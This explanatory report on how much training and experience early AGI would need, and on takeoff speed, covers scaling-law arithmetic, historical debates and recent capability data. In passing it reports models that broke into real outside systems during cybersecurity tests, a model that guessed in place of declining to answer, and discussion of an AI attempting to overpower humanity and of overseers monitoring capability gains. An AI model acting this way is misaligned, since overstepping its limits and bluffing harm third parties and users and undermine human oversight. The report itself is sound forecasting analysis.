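# How much training and real-world experience early AGI would need, and what that means for the speed of takeoff

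## What the question is and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of human cognitive work. The first AGI might learn as well as a gifted student and still lack what a surgeon, a negotiator or a chip engineer knows. People spend years gaining that knowledge by reading, watching others work, practising under supervision and finding out, sometimes much later, which of their decisions were mistakes. Nobody knows how much of this training and experience an AGI would need, or how fast it could get it. The answer affects the length of takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers have considered takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries.

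Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, described the novice version of such a system in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that success for his company might look like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first and would learn programming or medicine partly by trial and error. Patel distinguished a mind that already knows how to do every job in the economy from one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed that he meant the second. He added that a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning throughout life.

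### Learning ability and competence

Competence is what a system can do now. Learning ability is how quickly and widely it gains new competence from experience.

The more skilled of two people in the same trade can have the lower sample efficiency, meaning that they need more data or practice to reach a given level of skill. The summary *Ilya Sutskever* retells Sutskever's example of two competitive programmers. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every proof technique and contest trick, while the other practises for 100 hours and has a natural breadth of understanding. The first wins the contests, but the second is more sample-efficient and does better in a real engineering career. An employer who hired engineers on contest scores would pick the wrong person, because those scores measure competence at contests. Sutskever compared current AI models to an extreme version of the first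 programmer.

Theorists of machine intelligence need the same distinction. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AIXI as their upper limit. AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises average performance across all computable tasks, and no real computer can run it exactly. They point out that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a model's design and training procedure, scored over the whole lifetime of learning. A finished model has already learned from its training data, so it should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data.

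### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Most published definitions of AGI describe competence. Google (2025) defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions. One of them, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", explicitly requires learning, because the system must match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including picking up new skills.

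Forecasts differ by decades depending on the wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. When Sutskever's fifteen-year-old counts as an AGI also depends on the definition. It qualifies on its first day if AGI means a system that can do or learn to do human work, but only after its education if the system must already be able to do the work.

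Superintelligence is an AI well above the best humans, or large human organisations, in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They define AGI as an AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first one to be superhuman at many, because current models already are. A system at human-expert level in every field would fall between the two. Much of the experience in question is what a capable generalist would need to become a specialist in every field.

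The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a rapid rise in machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

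Good expected the machine to need an education. In the same paper, he has it learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and predicts that its instruction "will resemble that of a child", an idea close to the child machine that Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), gave the order of events. Engineers would first build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. The explosive development of science would come after this schooling, and Good did not estimate how long the schooling would last. An editor's note at the end of the essay raised two doubts that remain relevant: some problems might hold up even a very able machine for a long time, and human scientists might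 draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the speeds their usual names in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The clock starts at human-level machine intelligence and stops at radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, also gives the equation behind Bostrom's analysis:

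rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve through that effort. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one remained possible. Grace did not find the argument convincing as it stood. A need for long experience would count as recalcitrance, because extra effort produces little improvement while a learner waits for results.

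Other writers use "takeoff" for different intervals. According to AI Impacts, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In Tom Davidson's model, as the blog Astral Codex Ten describes it, takeoff runs from AI that can automate 20% of jobs to truly human-level AI. Davidson's interval ends about where Bostrom's begins, so a forecast of "three years" means something different in each.

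Bostrom's starting point for takeoff, "human-level" AI, is also ambiguous. It can mean a system that learns as well as a person or one that performs as well as a trained person. The time a system spends learning the work is part of the takeoff only under the first meaning. This report counts that time, because AGI includes systems that can learn work they cannot yet do.

### How developers make a current model

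An AI model today is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and the model produces gibberish. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the model has learned.

The first stage, pretraining, uses large amounts of recorded text or other data. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half yields an error of 0.69, and one in a hundred yields 4.6. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Knowing some chemistry helps the model predict a chemistry textbook, so it acquires a great deal of knowledge that nobody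 set out to teach it item by item.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce worked examples, usually ones that human experts have written or checked. The arithmetic is much the same as before, but the examples now show the behaviour the developers want, such as a clear answer to a question or a correct fix for a faulty program.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at a task. It might try a mathematics problem a hundred times. A checking program, a person or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more probable. This requires an RL environment, which consists of a set of tasks, a place to attempt them and a way to score the results. A programming environment can score an attempt in seconds by running a suite of tests. A negotiation environment would need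 a counterpart who reacts as real people do and a way to tell a good settlement from a bad one.

Post-training is the work developers do on a model after pretraining. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the second International AI Safety Report found that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training. It also found that performance remained uneven, with models that excelled in complex settings failing at simple tasks such as counting objects.

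Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed after release. The model can still use whatever is in its current input, such as a company's manual or a record of the past hour's work. Using this information without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Unlike a trainee surgeon, who learns from each operation, a model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one task to the next unless someone supplies notes from the earlier task or the developers use records of it in a later round of training. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a full new training run. Models with fixed weights lack this ability, and Sutskever's fifteen-year-old would depend on it.

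### What sets the speed

How long takeoff would last after the first AGI depends on how competent the system is at the start, how much more experience it needs, and how fast it can gather and share that experience.

Starting competence depends largely on how developers reach AGI. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level machine might improve quickly by reading the whole internet. Grace replied that such a machine would probably have read most of it by the time it reached human level. Pretraining fits Grace's reply, since the reading comes first. A system built this way would begin with far more book knowledge than any fifteen-year-old and would have less left to learn from books.

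The experience still needed depends on the field as well as the learner. Some skills rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and never fully write down, such as a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on tissue. Greater sample efficiency reduces the practice needed for such skills, but it doesn't supply observations that nobody has made.

Digital systems can gather and share experience in ways that no human profession can. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can copy an AI together with its memory, and that identical copies can pool the weight updates each derives from its own experience. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies working throughout the economy could merge what they learned and so become functionally superintelligent, even if none of them improved AI software. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but said that the world is big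 and that things in it move at different speeds. Genewein and colleagues also note that sharing has a technical limit, because a record of what another agent did and saw can lack the causal information a learner needs to make its own decisions. Another limit is feedback delay, the time between an action and a result that shows whether it worked.

A made-up case shows how much these quantities matter. Let *E* be the hours of experience that a learner needs to pass the best specialists in a field, and *S* the hours that its starting competence is worth. The system practises around the clock, and sharing between copies multiplies its useful practice by *m*. Suppose also that *r* rounds of trial and correction have to follow one another, each with a feedback delay of *d* days. Then, roughly,

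time in days = the larger of (*E* − *S*) / (24 × *m*) and *r* × *d*

Keep the learning ability the same throughout, and set *r* at 20.

| Experience needed | Starting competence | Gain from sharing | Feedback delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 4,000 hours | tenfold | one hour | 25 days |
| 10,000 hours | none | tenfold | one hour | 42 days |
| 10,000 hours | 4,000 hours | none | one hour | 250 days |
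| 1,000,000 hours | 4,000 hours | tenfold | one hour | 11 years |
| 10,000 hours | 4,000 hours | tenfold | one year | 20 years |

The same learner takes under four weeks in the top row and two decades in the bottom row, and only the feedback delay differs. Extra copies of the learner would not shorten the two decades, because each round has to wait for the previous round's result. Learning in fewer rounds would shorten them, and so would a simulation or an early sign that predicted the final result.

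A takeoff covers nearly all fields, and separate groups of copies could study different fields at the same time. Its length would then depend on the slowest fields that superintelligence requires, and on how many of those can be left out while still covering "nearly all" fields. Learning ability may also change during the takeoff. In a software intelligence explosion, where AI sharply accelerates AI progress by improving AI software on existing hardware, *E* and perhaps *r* would shrink while the system was still learning.

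## Would a first general system start as a novice?

Many of the people who first planned a general machine intelligence expected it to begin as something like a child, because no team of programmers could write down everything an adult knows. Sutskever's comparison of such a system to a fifteen-year-old is a later version of the idea.

### The child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. Turing guessed that a machine could pass with about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years if they never had to discard any of their work. He thought a faster method seemed desirable.

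Turing wrote that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He therefore thought programmers could write a simple child program and have teachers educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and assumed as a first approximation that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

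Turing did not expect to find a good child program at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This resembles evolution, but Turing hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can guess at a remedy. He didn't say how long each trial would last. If it takes years of schooling to judge a design, the search for a good one will take many times as long.

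Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach very slowly, since the information they convey can't exceed the number of times the teacher gives them. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing and was hit for every wrong guess. The machine would also need language. It could do without legs and perhaps without eyes, and he cited Helen Keller to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

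Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, turned the idea into an engineering plan. His OpenCog project would first build the parts of a mind and then teach an "artificial toddler" that controlled a body in a simulated world. *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) described virtual environments for teaching and testing such early systems, modelled loosely on human preschools. Others in the small field of AGI research thought similarly. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012), a roadmap by twelve authors, took major themes from developmental psychology.

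An AI that started with a toddler's abilities would not necessarily need years to mature, because it could run faster than a brain. Sixteen years of waking life come to about 340 million seconds. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated, a computer that performs 10^18 could do the same amount of processing in about six weeks, and the largest AI data centres of 2026 are faster than that. But small children learn a great deal from how other people react to them, and people would not react any faster to a machine that thinks faster. If a machine needs to learn this way, faster hardware will help little until it can learn by interacting with other machines.

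Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), argued that a first AGI would have to start like a baby, and that this made a fast takeoff less likely. Coding even a child's knowledge by hand is nearly impossible, they wrote, and a general system must cope with environments its designers didn't foresee. It therefore has to learn, and it starts with no experience. Learning takes time even for a powerful machine, because hardware is finite and the right data may not be available. An explosive rise would require the system to acquire hardware, software, knowledge or skill, and its overseers could watch for such gains and intervene. Even the most dramatic forecasts, they noted, did not have a system going from harmless to dangerous in a single step.

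Bieger and colleagues conceded that a system able to both read and use the internet might take in vast amounts of knowledge, and said that anyone who wanted to avoid a fast takeoff should keep it from doing so. The developers of today's leading models instead began by training them on internet data. Bieger and colleagues were right that a system would have to learn its knowledge rather than have it entered by hand, but they wrongly assumed that this learning would come after the system was already general, under its teachers' supervision.

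### Content and architecture

In an older debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how quickly an ignorant but well-designed machine could catch up. They debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and live in 2011. Both used the terms "architecture" and "content", which Issawiki's *Architecture*, a wiki page of quotations from the dispute, tries to define. Hanson called a system's most important and least modular features its architecture, and its small modular features its content. Roughly, architecture is the basic design, including how the system learns, while content is the facts, routines and strategies it can use.

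Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) describes, and rejects, the fast scenario, in which a weak start hardly matters. A research team discovers a powerful insight into thinking in general and builds an AI around it. The AI uses its advantage to find the next insight and rebuilds itself, repeatedly, until it is extremely good at learning. Although it began with almost no knowledge, a few weeks later it knows more than the rest of the world put together.

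Hanson argued against it by citing the experience of the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program Eurisko searched for new rules of thumb and won tournaments of a war game with tactics no human player had thought of. Programs of this kind made promising discoveries at first, then stalled once they had used up what their starting rules could yield. Lenat concluded that ignorance was the main obstacle, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, as logical statements, until the system knew enough to ask questions and read for itself.

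In 2008 Hanson expected serious AI projects to want Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost none. He proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. Cyc might still do some counting and logic, he said, but it would turn out to have no knowledge of the real world, because the meaning had been in the heads of the people who read its output.

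The two also drew opposite lessons from human evolution. Humans completely outclass chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a better mental design opens up whole fields of knowledge. Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture, because language let people pass on and accumulate what they had found out. He thought people with improved brains, left in a forest without that culture, would lose out to ordinary people who had it.

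Later events support parts of both positions. Entering knowledge by hand failed. Cyc grew to about 25 million statements, but the language models that now far surpass it do not build on it. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc still did not learn fast, and wondered whether it had too little content or the wrong kind. A general learning method did acquire the content, much as Yudkowsky's side would suggest. The transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, learns language, images, speech and computer code with fairly small changes to the design.

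But the method has produced broadly capable models only when developers trained them on a large share of what people have written. Board games are an exception, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players in 2017 without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took that result as evidence for his view, and Hanson replied that he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly.

Hardware also mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a roughly human-level mind, given the right program. A reader commenting on a rerun of Hanson's post *I Heart CYC* came closer. The reader argued that people learn nearly everything they know from a starting set of instructions smaller than some existing software, so perhaps AI systems learned slowly simply because computers were too weak. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes came when hardware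 became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the following decade well.

The Issawiki page raises the question of how to classify a simple learning program that becomes clever only after a great deal of data and computation. The old terms fit such a system badly because it has two levels, the training program and the learned weights. A program that trains a small language model fits into a few hundred lines of code, which is as simple as Yudkowsky could have wished. But the content is in the weights, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them, as much detail as Hanson said a mind must have.

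When a system gets its content, and from where, matters for the length of takeoff. A machine can absorb the written part of Hanson's "vast base" in a few months of training because people have already discovered and recorded it. His obstacle still applies to whatever they did not record.

### An uneven start

A child can tell when its mother is cross and mop up a spilled drink years before it can follow a chemistry textbook. A language model learns in the opposite order because it learns from records, and people record their results much more fully than the small corrections that led to them. The model therefore finishes pretraining with broad knowledge and little practice, and developers then add practical skill field by field.

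The leading models of late 2026 still show this pattern, though at a much higher level than a few years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR counts tasks of a given length as within a model's reach if it succeeds half the time. That success rate is impressive for tasks this long, but too low for unsupervised work.

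In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on only 4% a few weeks earlier, so training can evidently reduce the fault. GPT-6.2 Astra has far more medical and legal knowledge than a junior doctor or lawyer, but a junior who bluffed that often would soon lose their job.

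Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 showed an odder mixture of expert skill and poor judgment. Its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Few people have the skills to break in, but a supervisor would expect a new employee to stop and check whether the target was real.

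Current models' competence varies by field, so neither "novice" nor "expert" describes them. In the formula for learning time, *S* (the experience that a system's starting competence is worth) may exceed any specialist's experience in one subject and be close to zero in another. A first AGI developed from these models would probably be uneven in the same way.

A first AGI could still resemble Sutskever's novice if it came from a new learning method that needed much less data. But its developers would have little commercial reason to keep it from reading. It could study the same recorded material as today's models, perhaps in less time, and like them would soon have read about far more than it had done. It seems likely to remain a novice only if reading somehow interferes with the new method, or if the developers withhold knowledge for safety, as Bieger and colleagues wanted.

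Knight Lee (2024) argued in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that developers do not understand the systems they train, so they can improve a skill only if they can tell good results from bad. They can evaluate engineering, but to evaluate long-term strategy they would have to wait years to see how the system's decisions turned out. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to select for good judgement in people, but it selected only weakly for engineering talent, because a tribe needs to invent the spear only once. Human engineers may therefore be easier to beat than human strategists. Lee added that an AI with mediocre instincts might still make excellent decisions by thinking about each one for much longer.

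Seth Herd replied to Lee that people learn wisdom by paying attention to stories of others' successes and failures, not mainly by waiting for their own results, and that an AI can read far more of these stories than any person. Lee accepted the point but thought the stories were a biased sample, because people pass on events that are surprising or confirm their beliefs, and leave out awkward details. Many people who know a lot of business history have poor business judgement.

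Herd's account fits how language models acquired their knowledge and explains why they can often give sensible advice about decisions they have never faced. The results from 2026 support Lee on the narrower point that reading about good judgement has not been enough to make models exercise it reliably. Models that have read many warnings against bluffing and carelessness still bluff and take careless risks.

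The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues for a weak start without comparing AGI to a child. In 2022 titotal predicted that the first AGI would be a buggy mess, and the essay *The bullseye framework* (2023) summarises the case. All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so by default an AGI will have flaws too. Its developers will remove the ones that hurt its performance at its main job and leave most of the others. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed conspiracy theories that never made him worse at chess. The system could look for its own faults by experiment, but it would have to rely on its own faulty judgement, like a reasoner who is almost certain that the earth is flat and responds to contrary evidence by inventing bigger conspiracies.

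In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur Go player, beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human professional, in 14 of 15 games. Researchers had trained a second program to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned the trick it found. He slowly surrounded a large ring of KataGo's stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, and KataGo did not defend against a threat that a moderately strong human would have noticed. KataGo had gained its strength mainly by playing against itself, and such positions seldom came up in those games.

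In discussion with readers, titotal distinguished the capability a system needs to attempt a very hard plan from the capability it needs to succeed. The example was a plan to overpower humanity, but the distinction applies to any long and unfamiliar undertaking, such as running a company or a research institute. In titotal's view, succeeding takes far more capability than attempting, so many systems will try and fail before one succeeds.

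One reader objected that a system that knew its own weaknesses could avoid plans that depended on them, or practise first. titotal said that any long plan involving many unpredictable people contains difficult steps, and compared these to a backflip, which nobody lands at the first attempt however many manuals they have read. Another reader thought a patient system could wait until it had learned enough, but titotal replied that rival systems might overtake it in the meantime. A third reader said that generally intelligent people teach themselves what they need in a new field without anyone "debugging" them, and that an AGI should be able to do the same.

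An AGI can by definition learn what it lacks, so that last objection refutes the idea that the flaws are permanent. The remaining disagreement is about how long the learning takes. The same reader thought the gap between the thresholds was short, because AI had gone from beating good Go players to beating the best within months. titotal replied that this happens where a machine can practise against itself or has masses of data in a convenient form, and pointed to self-driving cars, which rare events on the road had kept short of perfection for far longer than their makers predicted.

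### How long machines stay near human level

Yudkowsky had long argued that the range of human ability is narrow. In his view, the distance from a village idiot to Einstein, which looks large to people, is small on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible superintelligences, so an improving AI should cross it quickly. The history of particular fields gives some idea of how long the crossing takes, though the estimate depends heavily on when one starts measuring.

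| Field | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program beats an amateur in a tournament (1967) | Deep Blue beats the world champion (May 1997) | 30 years |
| Chess | A program beats a grandmaster in a tournament (1988) | Deep Blue beats the world champion (May 1997) | 9 years |
| Go | A program beats a professional with a nine-stone head start (2008) | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player (May 2017) | 9 years |
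| Go | AlphaGo beats a professional on equal terms (October 2015) | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player (May 2017) | 19 months |
| Mathematics | Language models fail at arithmetic (2023) | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI (November 2026) | about 3 years |
| Mathematics | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI (November 2026) | 16 months |

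Chess doesn't fit Yudkowsky's picture well. Programs took three decades to go from beating an amateur to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even after that, the best players could sometimes play them evenly, as Vladimir Kramnik did when he drew a match with a leading program in 2002. Progress depended largely on faster computers, which let programs examine more moves, and computers took years to become fast enough.

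Progress was faster in Go, especially at the top level. In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a head start when it defeated the European champion, Fan Hui. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

Mathematics is the most informative of the three cases, because general-purpose language models made most of the progress and the subject is much broader than a board game. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got only 59% of its answers right when multiplying two three-digit numbers. In July 2024 specialised systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them. A year later general models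 from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon. The problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, are much harder, and those in its top level, Tier 4, are research-grade. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, was proved two months later.

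Models therefore went from the level of the best school students to results beyond any living mathematician in well under two years. Their abilities remained uneven. The mathematical results that OpenAI posted in October 2026 contained solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, mostly with a single prompt. No mathematician could match that output, but the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is the aim of mathematics.

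These intervals also measure how long an industry took to move its systems through the human range in mathematics, rather than how long a single model took to learn. Developers trained a series of new models, each starting from random weights or from an earlier version's, with more computing power, better methods and a great deal of money. An AGI might cover the same range faster if it could learn continually, but perhaps not if it had to wait for the next training run.

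In fields like mathematics, though, a weak start would barely delay takeoff. Nearly everything mathematicians know is in print. A computer can check a formal proof, often within seconds or minutes, so developers can run as many attempts as they can pay for and train the system on the successes. Much of programming has the same advantages.

Chess, Go and mathematics are a biased sample for this reason. Researchers picked them partly because a machine could practise them easily and the results were easy to check. Driving, where a mistake can kill and dangerous situations are rare, took much longer. A robot car completed a long desert course in 2005, but Waymo didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in one American city. Knight Lee's long-term strategist would find it even harder to learn, with perhaps a few dozen results in a career and no agreed way to separate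 skill from luck.

Poor scoring can also hide progress. If nobody can measure good judgement in diplomacy or management, a model could surpass most practitioners without anyone noticing for a while. METR reported in November 2026 that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. This is some evidence that skill spreads beyond the fields developers can grade, though it doesn't show when models will surpass experts there.

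A first AGI that grew out of models like these would probably surpass the best mathematicians before it matched an ordinary professional in its weakest fields, so it might never be at "human level" in every field at once. How long takeoff lasted from there would depend on how fast it could learn subjects with few written records and slow results.

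## Learning from recorded data, and why people need so much less

Pretraining works best on well-documented subjects, where models already do well. Predicting the next word of a German sentence requires knowing some grammar, and a model can reliably predict the last digit of the answer to a physics problem only if it can do the calculation.

A model trained on recorded data can't learn from it what nobody recorded. Therapists rarely publish transcripts of their sessions, because patients expect privacy. Records also describe the decision someone made much more often than what would have happened otherwise. A model trained on every book on therapy learns the theory and the famous cases, much as a student does before meeting a patient, but the student needs only a few hundred books.

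### How much more a model reads

Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, eighteen years of sixteen-hour days come to about 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so the change of unit hardly matters here. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives 200 billion tokens as the low end for a typical training set, and even that is a thousand times Patel's total for an 18-year-old.

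Children also see, hear and touch things, and Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) counts a second of video as roughly 30 tokens. At that rate, eighteen years of waking sight come to about 11 billion tokens, near the bottom of Patel's range.

| What counts as data | Person by age 18 | Leading model | Ratio |
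|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 200 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Language and all the senses | 10–100 billion tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 100 to 10,000 |

The ratio that includes sensory data is much less certain, because nobody knows how many tokens one second of sight is worth to a child.

Developers also use more text than they need. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less, so a company with many users will often choose the small model. Villalobos and colleagues note that Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of ten relative to the usual rule for getting the best model from a training budget. This practice explains a factor of a few in the language gap, but not most of it.

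### Whether a bigger model would need less

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a model the size of a brain would need far less text.

A formula from 2022 gives an idea of how much less. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results to

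L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the model's average prediction error on new text, measured as −log *p*. *N* is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because no predictor could foresee every word a writer will choose. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. The constants *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

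Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. A developer on a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. That lowers the size term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the full derivation and finds the resulting advice robust.

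Now let *N* grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. The total error stays the same if the data term grows to take its place, from B/D^β to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. The amount of data can then shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants give a factor of 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected constants give 7.1, as does a separate fit to another dataset in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

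With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted error is 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, 0.08 comes from the model's limited size and 0.08 from its limited data. An infinitely large model could reach the same error with about 190 billion tokens, still more than 900 times what a young adult has heard and read. With only 200 million tokens, that model would have an error of about 3.7 and would typically give the correct next token a probability of 2%, compared with Chinchilla's 14%.

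An infinite model is far outside the range of any experiment, and the formula is known to be weak there. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's forecasts get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the models it was fitted to and the models it predicts. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced errors of several percent to the assumption that size and data act independently. They got a much better fit by raising the sum of the two terms to a power. The factor keeps the same algebraic form in their version, but the constants change.

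| Constants from | α | β | Data saved by unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, existing set of models | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own set of models | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

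Even these figures are probably generous for ordinary training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that when developers train larger and larger models on the same text, error on new text eventually rises because the models memorise their training data. So increasing model size alone cannot close a 50,000-fold gap, or even a 100-fold one.

The formula doesn't predict how a different way of learning would scale, since that would have its own constants and perhaps its own curve shape. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula to models that fill in hidden tokens throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar, but the best split of a compute budget used 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's. Another method could use much less. Patel concludes that people are on a different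 curve.

It is also unclear where a person would fall on any such curve. *L* measures how well a system predicts text, and a chemist can be very good at chemistry without being able to guess the next word of a chemistry paper.

### Evolution and the senses

A common objection is that a baby doesn't start from random weights. Evolution has shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps a fair comparison would count this as the baby's pretraining.

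Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network. It has about three billion letters, which take up less than a gigabyte at two bits each (Patel's figure is three gigabytes), and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces. The equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime.

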